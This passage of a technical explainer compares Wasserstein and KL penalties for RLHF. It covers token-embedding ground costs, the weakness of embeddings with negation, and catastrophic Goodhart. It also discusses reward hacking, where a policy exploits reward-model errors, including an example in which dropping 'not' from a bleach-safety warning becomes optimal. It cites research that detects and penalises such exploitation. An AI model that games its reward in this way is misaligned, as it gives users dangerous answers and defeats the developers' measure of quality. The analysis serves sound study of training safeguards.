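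Na and colleagues state that using φ in this way is equivalent, up to a constant, to penalising the Sinkhorn distance. This is not quite right, because the term they treat as constant contains the other dual variable, which depends on the policy and on the text so far. At a single position, leaving this term out is harmless, because holding φ fixed still gives the correct gradient. But each token also affects how far apart the two models are at later positions, and φ does not penalise that effect correctly.

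Gemma, the model in the main experiments, has about 256,000 tokens, so a full cost table would have 65 billion entries. WPR therefore uses two truncations. The first keeps the costs of moving each token to its 512 nearest neighbours and sets all other costs to infinity. The second keeps, at each position, each distribution's 128 most probable tokens and the token actually written, and merges the rest into one dummy token, so the table has at most 258 rows. Training takes 2.5% longer than with KL, and peak memory rises from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

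The first truncation changes what the method measures. If "table" is not among the neighbours of "cat", probability cannot move directly between them, and the distance may be infinite, as it can be with KL. When it is infinite, Sinkhorn's algorithm has no exact solution, but small constants in its divisions and a limit on the number of iterations keep the penalty finite.

### Results on small models

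Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to take part in dialogues. They tuned β separately for each penalty. They then had a version of GPT-4 compare two models' answers to 50 prompts, and repeated this five times. The criteria were relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency for summaries, and helpfulness alone for dialogue. The table shows how often each model beat the one trained with the usual KL penalty.

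| Penalty | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein (WPR) | 0.608 | 0.616 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.540 | 0.344 |
| KL from reference to policy | 0.040 | 0.564 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.204 | 0.424 |
| Total variation | 0.052 | 0.376 |

With 250 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 0.03, so WPR's advantage on Gemma-2B is unlikely to be chance. On Gemma-7B, WPR's win rate for summaries was 0.532, about one standard error above 0.5. On a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, WPR's win rate for dialogue was 0.560. A version of Gemma for programming solved 8.79% of test problems with WPR and 8.32% with KL.

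The result also depends on the number of Sinkhorn iterations. For summaries, Na and colleagues used ten, which gave a win rate of 0.608. With five, the win rate fell to 0.328, well below KL's. With 30, which should approximate the true Sinkhorn penalty more closely, it was 0.536. If WPR's advantage came from measuring the distance accurately, the extra iterations should not have reduced it. Wasserstein GANs did not produce better outputs either when their critics estimated the distance better.

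There is some evidence that the penalty reflects differences in meaning. Na and colleagues compared it with BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning. For dialogue, the correlation between a lower penalty and higher similarity was 0.17, against 0.02 for KL. For summaries, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.17. All four correlations are weak. The dialogue data came from a dataset covering both helpfulness and harmlessness, but GPT-4 judged only helpfulness, so the win rates are not evidence that WPR makes answers less harmful.

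### Earth-mover losses for next-token prediction

Token embeddings had served as a ground cost for training language models before WPR. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the data and treats all other tokens as equally wrong. If the text says "glad", the loss penalises "happy" no less than "table". Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *EMO*, add a loss based on the earth mover's distance, another name for W1. Their cost between two tokens is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the tokens' embeddings in the output layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

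The method pairs the model's distribution with the target independently, which avoids searching for the best transport plan. This generally gives an upper bound on the distance. The bound is exact when the target is a single token, because the only possible plan moves all the probability to that token.

Training on single tokens brings back the bias from the earlier coin example. Suppose the next word in some context is "glad" with probability 0.4, and "happy" or "sad" with probability 0.3 each. Let the distance be 0.2 between "glad" and "happy", and 0.4 between "sad" and either of the other two. A model with the right probabilities has an expected loss of 0.216, while a model that always writes "glad" has an expected loss of 0.18. Ren and colleagues keep the ordinary loss alongside the new one, which counteracts this pull towards a single word.

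They fine-tuned GPT-2 on six text collections and used MAUVE, a score out of 100, to measure how closely its output resembled human text. On one collection of Wikipedia articles, the score rose from 77.5 with ordinary training to 87.5 with EMO. In another test, a larger version of GPT-2 generated the training text, so its exact probabilities were available. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The larger model's perplexity on the trained model's output fell from 114 with ordinary training to 56 with EMO, but the trained model's perplexity on new text from the larger model rose from 70.1 to 74.9. We would expect this from the example if the added loss makes a model give too much probability to likely words and too little to rarer ones.

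EMO also helped on tasks that require understanding. LLaMA-7B averaged 75.0% over eight tests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, it averaged 75.4% with ordinary training and 79.0% with EMO. The largest gain was in recognising emotions in tweets, where accuracy was 53.5% with ordinary training and 65.6% with EMO.

In distillation, a small model learns from the whole next-token distribution of a larger one, the teacher. Because this distribution is known, training with exact W1 removes the single-token bias, but independent pairing still favours a single word. Ren and colleagues instead propose a loss that weights the error in each token's probability by that token's average cost to the teacher's tokens. This loss is zero when the two models agree, but it is less sensitive to meaning than exact W1. In the example, moving 0.1 of the probability from "glad" to "happy"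 gives a loss of 0.038, and moving it to "sad" gives 0.046, whereas exact W1 would give 0.02 and 0.04. Na and colleagues cite a distillation method that minimises the Sinkhorn distance to the teacher. This distance has the entropy bias described earlier unless the method corrects for it.

### What a Wasserstein penalty could guarantee

Suppose the quality of an answer is L-Lipschitz in the ground cost. If a developer trusts the reference model and keeps the W1 distance between it and the trained model below δ, then by the dual form of W1, average quality can fall by at most L·δ from the reference model's level, however wrong the reward model is.

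The same bound applies to the reward. If the reward is L-Lipschitz, moving the policy a distance W1 from the reference raises the expected reward by at most L·W1, while the penalty subtracts β·W1. When β is above L, the reference model is therefore already the best policy, so a useful penalty needs a smaller β.

For whole answers, the best policy under such a penalty has a simple form. It takes each answer y that the reference model would give and replaces it with the answer y′ that maximises

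r(y′) − β·d(y, y′),

where r is the reward. This is the adversary's problem from robust training, with β in place of the price γ. Here, the policy looks for a nearby answer with a higher reward, including one that the reward model overrates.

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. An answer that the reference model almost never gives therefore stays rare unless its reward is high enough. A Wasserstein penalty does not have this effect, because it depends on how close an answer is to the reference model's usual answers, not on how often the reference model gives it.

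Suppose the reference model almost always answers "Do not mix bleach with ammonia", with a reward of 5.0. Once in a million times it leaves out "not", and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 5.2. If the two sentences are 0.05 apart and β is 1, dropping "not" raises the reward by 0.2 and the Wasserstein penalty by 0.05, so the best policy under that penalty always gives the dangerous answer. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the probability of the dangerous answer rises by a factor of e², to about seven in a million.

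The KL penalty protects the user here only because β is large enough. At β = 0.01, the best policy under KL would give the dangerous answer more than 99% of the time. Na and colleagues used 0.005 and 0.001 for their KL models. Rewards on another scale would change these numbers, and training may stop long before it reaches the best policy. Even so, a KL penalty this weak does not reliably prevent rare answers from becoming common.

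### Opposites with similar embeddings

The Lipschitz guarantee is useful only if answers with very different effects are far apart. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are often similar. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, examined the token embeddings of 11 older language models using 231 pairs of antonyms. When both words of a pair fell into the same cluster of embeddings, their cosine similarity was typically 0.65 to 0.75. The average for all pairs of words in BERT, one of these models, was 0.415.

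Language models represent the difference between antonyms and synonyms. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on models' internal activations to label word pairs as antonyms, synonyms, one of two other relations, or unrelated. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy reached 98% for antonyms at the best layer, but only 74% for synonyms. Straight-line distance between embeddings gives this information too little weight.

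Whole sentences have the same problem. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine embedding models put this sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, and the ninth put them equally close. One model gave the negation a similarity of 0.96 and the paraphrase 0.88. Cao then tested sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. Among pairs rated 0.8 or more, a sentence's negation was closer to it than the other sentence in the pair in about 23% of cases. For ratings between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52%.

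A negation can be even harder to detect in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues took 1,200 words, built sentence pairs around them, and tested large language models and older embedding models. None of the models separated sentences with antonyms or negations as much as the researchers had expected.

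The Lipschitz constant L of answer quality is large when words with very different effects are close together. If "safe" and "unsafe" are 0.1 apart and swapping them changes an answer's quality by 10 points, L is at least 100. A policy at a W1 of 0.01 from its reference can then change "safe" to "unsafe" in 10% of its answers, which lowers average quality by one point.

A developer can choose a better ground cost. Cao gives more weight to the dimensions that respond to negation, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes an embedding model on synthetic examples. Both report large improvements on tests of negation. But a guarantee needs the Lipschitz condition to hold for every pair of answers the policy might produce, including pairs that differ by a wrong dose, reversed names or a missing step in a safety procedure. These differences can also change an answer's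 effect while most of its words stay the same.

Distances between token embeddings are also partly arbitrary. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of an internal vector with the token's output embedding. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that transforming all the embeddings by an invertible matrix, with a matching change to the internal vectors, leaves every output probability the same. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, if the vectors vary in enough directions, the only changes that preserve the probabilities are these transformations and a common shift of all the embeddings.

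Such a matrix could stretch one direction tenfold, increasing the distance between two antonyms that differ in that direction. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the ordinary inner product gives no canonical geometry of a model's representations. Two models that behave identically can therefore receive different Wasserstein penalties, even though their KL penalties are always the same. A developer can also choose a matrix that moves "safe" away from "unsafe" without changing how the model behaves.

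### From tokens to whole answers

WPR adds up distances between next-token distributions. Summing KL divergences this way gives the KL divergence between the distributions of whole answers. Wasserstein distances don't add up like this, so their sum can be small even when the answers are completely different.

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and they are not. The reference model begins its answer with "No" except once in a million times, when it begins with "Yes" and explains why the combination is safe. The policy always begins with "Yes", then continues exactly as the reference model would after that word. If "Yes" and "No" are 0.1 apart, the token distances add up to 0.1, because the models agree at every later position. But if the answers are 200 tokens long and their corresponding tokens are typically 1 apart, the distance between the whole answers is about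 200. The KL penalty is log 1,000,000, or about 13.8, whether the developer computes it from tokens or from whole answers.

To bound the distance between whole answers, we need to know how strongly earlier words affect later ones. Suppose that replacing an earlier token at cost c moves each later next-token distribution by at most κ·c in W1, and that the policy and the reference model are within δ of each other after any given text. Pairing their answers token by token then gives a total distance of at most

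δ · ((1 + κ)^N − 1)/κ

for answers of N tokens. With κ = 0.1 and N = 100, the multiplier is about 138,000. Errors build up as they do in flow models, where the factor was e^L. In the example, κ is at least about 10 at many positions, since replacing "No" with "Yes" costs 0.1 and moves later tokens by about 1.

Total variation gives a bound without κ. At each position it is at most W1/d_min, with d_min now measured between tokens, and the total variations at successive positions add up. If S is the average sum of token distances along the policy's answers, then for any set A of whole answers

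P(A) ≤ P_ref(A) + S/d_min.

With d_min = 0.1, the developer would need an S of at most 0.001 to limit additional harmful answers to 1%. In the medicine example, S/d_min is 1, so the bound places no limit on additional harmful answers. The bound also requires exact token distances, but WPR computes its penalty from a truncated and smoothed version.

### Reward over-optimisation

The KL penalty in RLHF is mainly meant to prevent reward over-optimisation, in which a policy's reward keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether the penalty can prevent this depends on the reward model's extreme errors. They write the reward as true quality plus an error and ask how much reward a policy can gain at a given KL divergence.

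If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that very high rewards are far more common than under a normal distribution, a policy can raise its average reward by any amount while its KL divergence from the reference stays close to zero. Suppose the reference model's answers have a reward above t with probability 1/t². A policy that gives such answers with probability 10/t instead raises its average reward by about 10 points or more. For t = 1,000,000, only one answer in 100,000 has such a reward, and the KL divergence is less than 0.0002. With normally distributed rewards, the same KL divergence allows a gain of less than 0.02 standard deviations. If the high rewards come from errors in the reward, the average true quality may hardly change. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

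They prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit. They note that errors in practice do not seem to be independent of quality. The two open reward models they tested appeared light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards from one of them. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would result in a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

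A Wasserstein penalty could prevent this failure even with heavy tails. If the reward is L-Lipschitz, an answer that scores t points higher than an ordinary one must be at least t/L away from it. A model that gives such answers with probability 10/t is then at least 10/L from its reference in W1, however large t is. This advantage disappears if the reward model gives very high scores to answers that are close to ordinary ones, since L is then too large to be useful. Limiting the reward to a fixed range also prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and does not require a ground cost.

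Other recent methods penalise signs that the reward model is unreliable. Dai and colleagues argue that a KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting point regardless of where the reward model is accurate. Their method gives the lowest possible value to tokens that the reward model's training data do not support, and leaves the policy free to choose among the rest. They report that it prevented over-optimisation better than earlier methods, again using a stronger model instead of human judges.

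In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the activations in a model's final layer change in a characteristic way when the policy exploits the reward model. They measure the "energy loss", the drop in the total size of the activations from the layer's input to its output, and penalise its change from the reference model. On Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 preferred their model in 59% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and a model trained with a KL penalty in 11%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 46% and 21%. Against a model trained without any such penalty, they were 78% and 10%, which suggests that the KL penalty had helped too.

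Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty for tasks where a program can check the answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the penalty slows training and may not improve the results. It instead proposes penalising the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy towards regions where small changes hardly affect the reward. In the paper's experiments, this did better than the KL penalty with reward models, rule-based rewards for mathematics, and another language model as the judge.

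Ackermann and colleagues' theory assumes, as the Wasserstein guarantee does, that true quality is L-Lipschitz. Under this assumption, if the reward changes much faster than that between two similar answers, the reward model must be wrong about them. They acknowledge that a suitable distance is "difficult to define for LMs" and suggest using the model's own internal representations. If these place a sentence close to its negation, a reward model that correctly scores the two very differently would appear to be wrong.
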